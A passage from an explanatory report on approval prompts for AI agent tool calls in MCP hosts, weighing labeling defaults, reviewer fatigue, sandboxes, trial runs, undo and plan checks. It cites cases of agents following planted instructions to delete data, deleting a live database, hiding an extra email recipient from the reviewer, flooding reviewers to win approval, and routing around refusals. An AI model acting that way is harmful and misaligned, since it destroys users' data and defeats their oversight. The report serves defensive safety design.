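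An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95). About 70 percent have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint, and 20 percent have only the hint. Some developers expect the client to ask for confirmation. For example, a server that controls QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its instructions, MCP clients "gate destructive tool calls themselves".

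Yao and colleagues also tested what can happen when no one asks the user for approval. A user told an agent to delete one note, and the list of notes contained a planted instruction to delete another, titled "tax records 2025". Across four kits and five inexpensive models, the agent deleted the second note in 479 of 1,200 runs. One model never tried to delete it. When the delete tool's only protection was a destructive hint, all 180 attempts succeeded.

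The researchers paired every destructive tool with every host to estimate how often a person gets to decide. They counted a pair as unapproved if the call would run without anyone's approval. The table shows the results for the 25 applications, with three hypothetical changes. "Harmless" tools are those that the program flagged but the models classified as not destructive.

| Rule | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
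|---|---|---|---|
| Today's defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions to the user | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host asks unless a hint declares the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user confirms | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to the user helps little because few servers send any. Requiring every destructive tool to get confirmation through the host would mostly result in refusals, since most hosts can't relay the question. The cautious default in the third row, which treats unlabeled tools as dangerous, closes most of the gap because few destructive tools have a hint that would exempt them.

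In the remaining 5.4 percent of pairs, the author labeled a destructive tool read-only or non-destructive, and the server doesn't request confirmation either. A rule for unlabeled tools can't catch these mislabeled ones. A host that skipped confirmation only for tools labeled read-only would catch those falsely labeled non-destructive, but it would prompt users more often.

The 5.4 percent is also too low because it covers only tools that the program flagged. In the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, the program missed most of the destructive tools, including some that their authors had declared safe. Including the missed tools raises the share to at least 10.6 percent across all 41 hosts. The true share could be higher because this calculation assumes that tools the program never found have no hints.

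The 82.6 percent also comes from an unusual group, tools that looked risky enough to flag but turned out to be harmless. The program's name check ignored tools whose names begin with words such as `get` or `list`, so plain lookups like `list_tables` are mostly absent. How often a cautious host would interrupt people for these lookups depends on how many of their authors use hints.

Pairs aren't weighted by usage, so an application with ten thousand users counts as much as one with ten million, and a rarely called tool counts as much as a frequently called one. The result also depends on which applications are included. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers today's 60.7 percent to 47.5 percent. A pair counts as approved if the host shows a prompt, even if the user never reads it.

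### Do the losses outweigh the prompts?

A host that treats unlabeled tools as dangerous shows many prompts for every deletion it might prevent, so this policy is justified only if the average probability that an unlabeled tool is destructive exceeds the threshold p*.

The studies above allow a rough estimate of that probability. In the repositories that Yao and colleagues checked in full, 21 percent of tools were destructive. An estimated 70 percent of destructive tools have neither a confirmation step nor a destructive hint, and 58.8 percent of all tools in the random sample have no hints. An unlabeled tool is then destructive with a probability of about

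0.21 × 0.70 / 0.588 = 0.25.

The uncertainty in the 70 percent figure alone means the 25 percent estimate could be anywhere from 15 to 31 percent. The estimate also combines two samples and ignores that some tools without a destructive hint have other hints. Still, 25 percent is close to the 21 percent for tools in general, so a missing label is weak evidence of whether a tool is dangerous.

In the earlier example with a $5,000 loss, the threshold was 2.5 percent for an attentive reviewer and 15 percent for a weak one, so an unlabeled tool should trigger a prompt in both cases. With a $500 loss, the attentive reviewer's threshold is 25 percent, and the prompt only breaks even.

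People also call harmless tools more often than destructive ones. If each harmless tool gets ten times as many calls, only about 3 percent of prompts for unlabeled tools concern a destructive one. With the $5,000 loss, that share is barely high enough to justify asking an attentive reviewer and far too low to justify asking a weak one.

A host can address this objection by letting the user exempt a harmless tool after its first prompt. Half of the servers in the random sample offer eight tools or fewer, so a new server would typically cause about eight prompts instead of one per call. But the user has to recognize which tools are harmless, and a permanent exemption for `run_query` would also let `DROP TABLE` run without a prompt. Saltzer and Schroeder were skeptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* describes a compromise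 in which ChatGPT remembers the user's choice for a tool only within the current conversation.

The objection is strongest where little can go wrong. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. A sandbox is a much better reason to skip confirmation than a missing label, because it limits the damage even if the tool is destructive. The code editor VS Code normally asks for confirmation before a tool call, but not when the server runs in a sandbox.

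### Does the reviewer catch enough?

Treating unlabeled tools as dangerous sends more destructive calls to the reviewer, but the extra prompts may make the reviewer less attentive. By Yao and colleagues' estimates, a host that prompts for approval only when a tool has a destructive hint covers at most 30 percent of destructive tools: the 20 percent that have only the hint, and up to 10 percent that may have both the hint and a confirmation step. A host that prompts for every tool not declared safe covers at most 89 percent.

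Suppose unwanted calls are spread evenly across destructive tools, and reviewers stay alert under the optimistic default but tire under the cautious one. The catch rates below come from the students who rejected risky apps, the hypothetical day at the shop, and Anthropic's testers.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, fresh | Catch rate, tired | Unwanted calls stopped, optimistic default | Unwanted calls stopped, cautious default |
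|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 87% | 55% | 26% | 49% |
| Invented day | 80% | 20% | 24% | 18% |
| Anthropic's testers | 17% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

Treating unlabeled tools as dangerous sends about three times as many destructive calls to the reviewer, so it loses its advantage if the reviewer's catch rate falls to a third of what it was. The students' catch rate fell much less than that over 71 warnings, but the testers' fell slightly more after 50 prompts. A user who adds one small unlabeled server probably won't see enough prompts to reach that point, but someone who connects ten might.

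A host can treat a tool as dangerous without asking a person every time. Shi and colleagues advise running tools with uncertain or high-risk behavior in a sandbox or with restricted permissions, which works whether or not anyone is paying attention. A host can also refuse the call, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's default. When Yao and colleagues ran Codex without a user present, it refused to call their delete tool because nobody could approve the deletion. Refusal suits unattended runs with valuable data, but it also stops harmless jobs that use unlabeled tools.

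### Would users leave the gate on?

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off, and a default that adds prompts could raise that share. In the forum thread *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a developer reports that ChatGPT asked for approval each time it used tools marked read-only, and calls it "really tedious" to keep allowing harmless queries.

How many users would have to give up on the gate before the cautious default did more harm than good? If the catch rate stays the same and a share x of users switch the gate off because of the extra prompts, the two defaults protect equally well when

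(1 − x) × 89% = 30%,

which gives x ≈ 66 percent. That is far above the quarter of sessions that start without prompts today, some of which would do so under any default. But switching off and fatigue add up. If the extra prompts also halve the catch rate, the break-even falls to about a third of users, which is much easier to imagine.

Users of the 32 hosts without an approval step have less to lose. If their host added approval prompts and they switched the prompts off, they would be no worse off than they are now.

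### What authors gain from a "safe" label

An author can make a tool more pleasant to use by declaring it safe, because it then causes fewer prompts. If the declaration is wrong, the user bears the loss. Even an honest author may mislabel a tool, because checking it for side effects takes work that mainly benefits other people.

The default affects whether developers have a reason to label their tools honestly. If unlabeled tools count as safe, the developer of `drop_table` can avoid prompts by leaving it unlabeled, while an honest label makes the tool more annoying to use. If unlabeled tools count as dangerous, `drop_table` triggers the same prompts with or without an honest label, so its developer gains nothing by omitting the label. The developer of `list_tables` then has a reason to label it as safe, to avoid unnecessary prompts.

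*Quick Fix* gives an example of the cautious default working as intended. In September 2025, Taylor turned on ChatGPT's developer mode, which treats every tool without a `readOnlyHint` as a write action and asks for confirmation by default. His server only fetched data from dev.to, a site for programmers, but ChatGPT listed all of its tools as write tools. After he added the missing hints, ChatGPT displayed the tools correctly.

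Developers get the same benefit from a false hint. In the forum thread *Apps SDK Confirm action button disappeared / stopped showing*, developers discuss a bug that kept ChatGPT's confirmation button from appearing. One recommended setting `readOnlyHint` to true as a "trick" to get around it. Another had set the hint while testing without a login and left it in place after adding a login. They seem to have been trying to get their apps working, not to deceive anyone, but they based the hint on its effect on the prompts rather than on what the tool did.

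The 5.4 percent in Yao and colleagues' calculation is probably an optimistic forecast, because tool authors wrote those hints when most of the hosts in the study ignored them. If every host asked unless a hint declared the tool safe, more tool authors would add such hints, and some of those hints would be wrong.

A host can limit the effect of a false hint by following the more cautious hint when two conflict. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for a tool with a destructive hint, even if another hint marks it as read-only. A host can also ignore "safe" hints from unknown servers. Basil Hosmer argued for a stricter rule when developers were reviewing MCP's original proposal, saying clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers.

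### What app directories require

The companies that run hosts also run directories where users find tools, and they can refuse to list unlabeled tools. Anthropic's directory policy requires each tool to have all applicable annotations and a description that matches what it does. Anthropic says in its FAQ that missing annotations are the top problem with submissions and account for 30 percent of rejections.

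Anthropic also rejects tools that mix safe and unsafe kinds of web request. If an `api_request` tool can either fetch or delete data depending on an argument, its author has to split it into separate read and write tools, which avoids the `run_query` problem.

OpenAI's *Plugins* guidelines call for a detailed justification of each hint. They reserve the read-only label for tools that have no side effects and are safe to retry, and they count sending data outside as a write action, so an email tool can't be labeled read-only. In *MCP submission blocked*, a developer describes a submission form that blocks progress until every tool has a true or false value for three of the hints. Reviewers also check whether the values are plausible. A rejection notice quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* cited at least one annotation that did not appear to match the tool's behavior.

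These rules make missing labels rare inside the directories, but false labels matter more as a result. In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, read-only tools can run without confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always cause a prompt. Yet Anthropic lists most new servers as "Community" after only an automatic scan. Reviewers run each tool only if Anthropic selects the server for a slower review that leads to a "Verified" label. Tools run the same way under either label, so a false read-only hint can remove prompts even if no person has tested the tool. Even a reviewer who tests each tool could miss a hidden deletion by checking only the tool's response and not the data.

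The directory rules also don't cover servers that users add themselves, so hosts still need a default for those. Within the directories, Shi and colleagues suggest that platforms could require evidence that a tool's description matches its code, especially for tools that can do serious damage. A tool's author would then have to support a "safe" label before hosts could use it to skip the prompts.

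## Ways to reduce both errors at once

The host can reduce both errors by using tools that are easier to label, resolving uncertain cases without asking a person, limiting the damage an action can do, or helping people answer prompts more accurately. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other.

### Splitting `run_query`

The shop can replace `run_query` with two tools. `read_query` uses a database account that can only read, and `write_query` uses an account that can change data. The host runs `read_query` calls without asking and requests approval before each `write_query` call. Since 97 of every 100 calls were lookups, prompts fall from 100 to 3 per 100 calls. If the model puts `DROP TABLE customers` into `read_query`, the database returns an error, regardless of the tool's hints.

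Some databases let a stored function run with its owner's permissions, so a read-only account that is allowed to call `purge_old_orders` could still delete rows. The administrator also has to deny the account permission to call such functions.

Wang and colleagues trace the Replit agent's deletion of a live database to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. With a read-only account, the same command would have failed. Users also seem comfortable treating read-only access differently. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1 percent of those asked were more willing to grant it than other permissions.

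The same idea works for whole environments. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes a read-only tier for browsing code and logs, a tier for edits and tests in an isolated workspace, and a full-access tier for credentials, deployment and destructive file operations. Such a split protects less if it relies on the server's annotations. MCPProxy, a program described in Dumbris's *Deep Dive* (2026), uses these annotations to sort calls into read, write and destructive permission levels, so a false `readOnlyHint` could put a deletion in the read level.

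Splitting tools takes work, because someone has to set up and maintain the accounts. It also doesn't stop `read_query` from exposing customer data or returning a comment that contains an attacker's instructions.

### Labels for each call

A host can't split a tool that belongs to someone else's server, but it could ask the server to label each call. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes adding a `tools/resolve` method to MCP for this. Before calling `run_query`, the client would request metadata for the specific arguments. The server could then label `SELECT name FROM customers` read-only and `DROP TABLE customers` destructive.

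The server may have information that the host can't get from the query, such as what `purge_old_orders` does. But a server with a dishonest or careless operator could return a false label for a call, just as it can for a tool. The extra message also delays the call.

Model Context Protocol lists the proposal as a draft. The protocol's interest group that is considering run-time labels can only make recommendations, according to its charter.

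### A class between "run" and "ask"

The risk of some tools remains uncertain even with better labels. Chow's reject option, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), lets a classifier decline to decide when it is too likely to be wrong. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the simplest version, in which both errors are equally bad. If declining is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier labels a tool only when the probability that the tool is risky is below 20 percent or above 80 percent.

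The two errors at an approval gate have very different costs, so the thresholds won't be symmetric. Let L = u × H be the expected loss per call if the tool is destructive. Suppose an inspection that costs k per call can reliably determine whether a tool is destructive. The host then asks the reviewer before running destructive tools and runs harmless ones without asking.

The table uses the earlier figures for an attentive reviewer, with c at $0.10, q at 80 percent and L at $5. The inspection costs 1 cent per call, as it would if someone spent $10 worth of time reading a tool's code and the agent then called the tool 1,000 times.

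| Choice | Expected cost per call | Cost for `archive_orders` (p = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Run | p × L | $1.50 |
| Inspect | k + p × (c + (1 − q) × L) | $0.34 |
| Ask | c + p × (1 − q) × L | $0.40 |

Inspecting is cheaper than running when

p > k / (q × L − c) ≈ 0.26%,

and cheaper than asking when

p < 1 − k / c = 90%.

Without the inspection, the host would run every tool whose probability of being destructive is below 2.5 percent and ask about the rest. With the inspection, the host catches destructive tools between 0.26 and 2.5 percent and stops asking about harmless tools between 2.5 and 90 percent. If the inspection cost more than 9.75 cents per call, the middle class between the two thresholds would disappear.

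A less reliable inspection makes the middle class smaller. If the inspection misses 17 percent of destructive tools, the rate at which Anthropic's two-stage check missed overeager actions, the upper threshold falls from 90 to about 12 percent. The host should then ask about `archive_orders` directly.

The thresholds also depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) avoids estimating costs by capping the share of each class that the classifier may leave undecided. A team that doesn't know H could use this method to limit the share of harmless tools and the share of destructive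 tools it has to inspect.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A tool from a new kind of server may deserve inspection even if the classifier gives it only a 0.1 percent chance of being destructive.

An automatic reviewer can handle many of the uncertain cases. Anthropic's check blocked 89 percent of the planted commands that people mostly approved. But Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewing model in the same way. Even a perfect model can't use a fact that nobody has written down, such as who still needs last year's orders.

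### Trial runs

A trial run replaces guesses about a command with a record of its effects. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds a program, but it might delete the source code in another project, because a file in the project determines what `clean` does.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command in an isolated container with the network switched off. Caper first saves the container's state, then records file changes, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved state and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try another approach.

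The Caper evaluation used 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without an approver, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
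| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approving model the observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks, while showing it predicted effects reduced only harm. The difference between 3.9 and 7.8 percent is four tasks, so it could easily be chance. The approving model also has to be good enough to use the evidence. With a weaker model, observed effects cut false blocks from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but harm rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent.

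Caper's sandbox added only about half a second to each allowed command, and model fees came to about 2 cents per task. On SABER, a separate benchmark of 682 tasks, Caper cut harmful outcomes from 19.7 to 6.7 percent, but the share of tasks that the agent completed safely also fell, from 57.4 to 48.6 percent.

A trial run in a container can't test sending a real email or payment, because the effects would reach outside the container. A malicious program could also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until later, and neither benchmark included such a program.

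The shop could do something similar inside its database by running a deletion in a transaction, counting the affected rows, and then either confirming the change or rolling it back. An open transaction may block other work on the same rows, so slow reviews are better done on a copy of the database.

### Undoing and delaying actions

If the user can undo an action, H falls and the threshold rises, so the host can show fewer prompts. In Kovalenko and Redchych's terms, a working undo can turn a destructive tool into an ordinary write tool, whose changes someone can correct later.

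In *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), a coding agent works on a private copy of the project, where it can edit files and run tests without approval. The user approves the accumulated changes before they reach the real project. In an evaluation on 28,087 tool calls from 52 real sessions, 1.12 percent of calls triggered approval prompts, or about 6 per session. When the host instead exempted only commands on an allowlist, 28.54 percent did, or about 154 per session.

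Making the copy took milliseconds, but it protects the project only if every file edit and command goes through the system. If the agent can still use the host's ordinary shell, it can change the real project directly. The final prompt may also cover dozens of files, so a reviewer could miss a bad edit among the good ones.

Undo helps only if someone uses it in time. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, a file system from Zhong and colleagues that shows the agent a summary of its changes and lets it reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. On SABER, harm was slightly more common with YoloFS than with no approval, partly because an agent can't take back a password it has already sent.

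A delay gives people time to notice. The shop could make `archive_orders` hide orders for a week before deleting them. Suppose an unwanted deletion costs $5,000 if nobody notices and $50 to reverse if someone does. If people notice 90 percent of unwanted deletions in time, the average loss is

H = 0.1 × $5,000 + 0.9 × $50 = $545,

and the attentive reviewer's threshold rises from 2.5 to about 23 percent. `archive_orders`, at 30 percent, still needs a prompt. If people notice 95 percent, the threshold rises to 42 percent and the tool can run without one.

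The right delay depends on how people use the data. A week is too short for a table that the shop needs only at year-end. Delays also hold up actions that people want, which matters little when deleting old orders but a lot when refunding a customer.

### Prompts that show the effect

If a prompt shows `DELETE FROM orders WHERE order_date < '2026-12-05'`, the reviewer has to work out what will happen. The host could instead display "Deletes 48,350 orders, including 212 placed since the last backup." A reviewer who expected to delete 140 test orders would probably notice the difference.

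The text shown to the reviewer must come from the call itself, because the agent's description may be wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes an agent that emails a report to the user's boss and secretly copies an outside address, but mentions only the boss in its description. The paper's gateway displays the actual recipients, file paths and other arguments on a card, then runs exactly the call that the reviewer approved. Running the exact call matters because in four of the eight agent frameworks the researchers could test, someone could change the call after approval.

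They gave 15 language models 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that looked suspicious.

| What the model saw | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| A card built from the call | 98% | 16% |

Much of the increase in false refusals came from placeholders in the test. Text such as "<report placeholder>" stood in for message bodies, and the models cited it in 88 of their 103 false refusals. Without those 88 refusals, the rate would be about 2 percent.

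The calculation should also include false refusals. Suppose each one costs $2 to sort out, and a reviewer with these catch rates sees a call to a destructive tool with an expected loss of $5. The prompt and the remaining losses cost $3.60 with the agent's description and $0.52 with the card. But at the 16 percent false refusal rate, the card raises the cost of each prompt for a harmless tool from $0.10 to $0.42, so accurate labels are still needed even with the better prompt.

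The study tested no people, and in many of its attacks the agent lied. The card would help less when the agent honestly describes a bad action. It also doesn't solve reviewer fatigue. In simulations, an agent that flooded a modeled human reviewer with requests got an unwanted action approved 45 to 60 percent of the time, even with limits on the number of requests.

Interviews and a survey by Salerno and colleagues suggest what people would look for on such a card. Of those asked, 76.6 percent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6 percent said the same of unexpected requests. One interviewee relies on backups and version control when deciding about deletions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how an action can be rolled back, and give stronger warnings when it can't.

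More detail isn't always better, though. In the same survey, 42.1 percent of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey figures are also self-reported. Nearly half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers refused.

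A prompt should also make clear what a refusal means. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his limits. The host could let users choose between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

### Approving a plan

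A host can also ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each action. This replaces many prompts with one and shows the user how the actions fit together. Claude Code offers this, and users reject 39 percent of its plans.

A user's approval may not cover everything the agent does later. A user who approves "remove last year's test orders" hasn't approved a query that removes every order before today. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed other projects too. The agent had permission to edit those projects, but the user hadn't asked it to.

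The host can deal with this by checking the actual changes against the user-approved outcome before accepting them. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents one such check, EffectMatch. In tests on 12 business tasks, it kept every correct run and rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault. If the shop's plan said "delete 140 test orders", such a check would stop a query that deleted 48,350, and the user wouldn't have to approve each query.

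Someone has to specify the correct outcome in advance, as the researchers did for their 12 tasks. This is easy for a known set of test orders but much harder for a request such as "fix this bug", where the user may not know which files need to change. For open-ended work, the host still has to ask the user about serious actions that the plan didn't specify.
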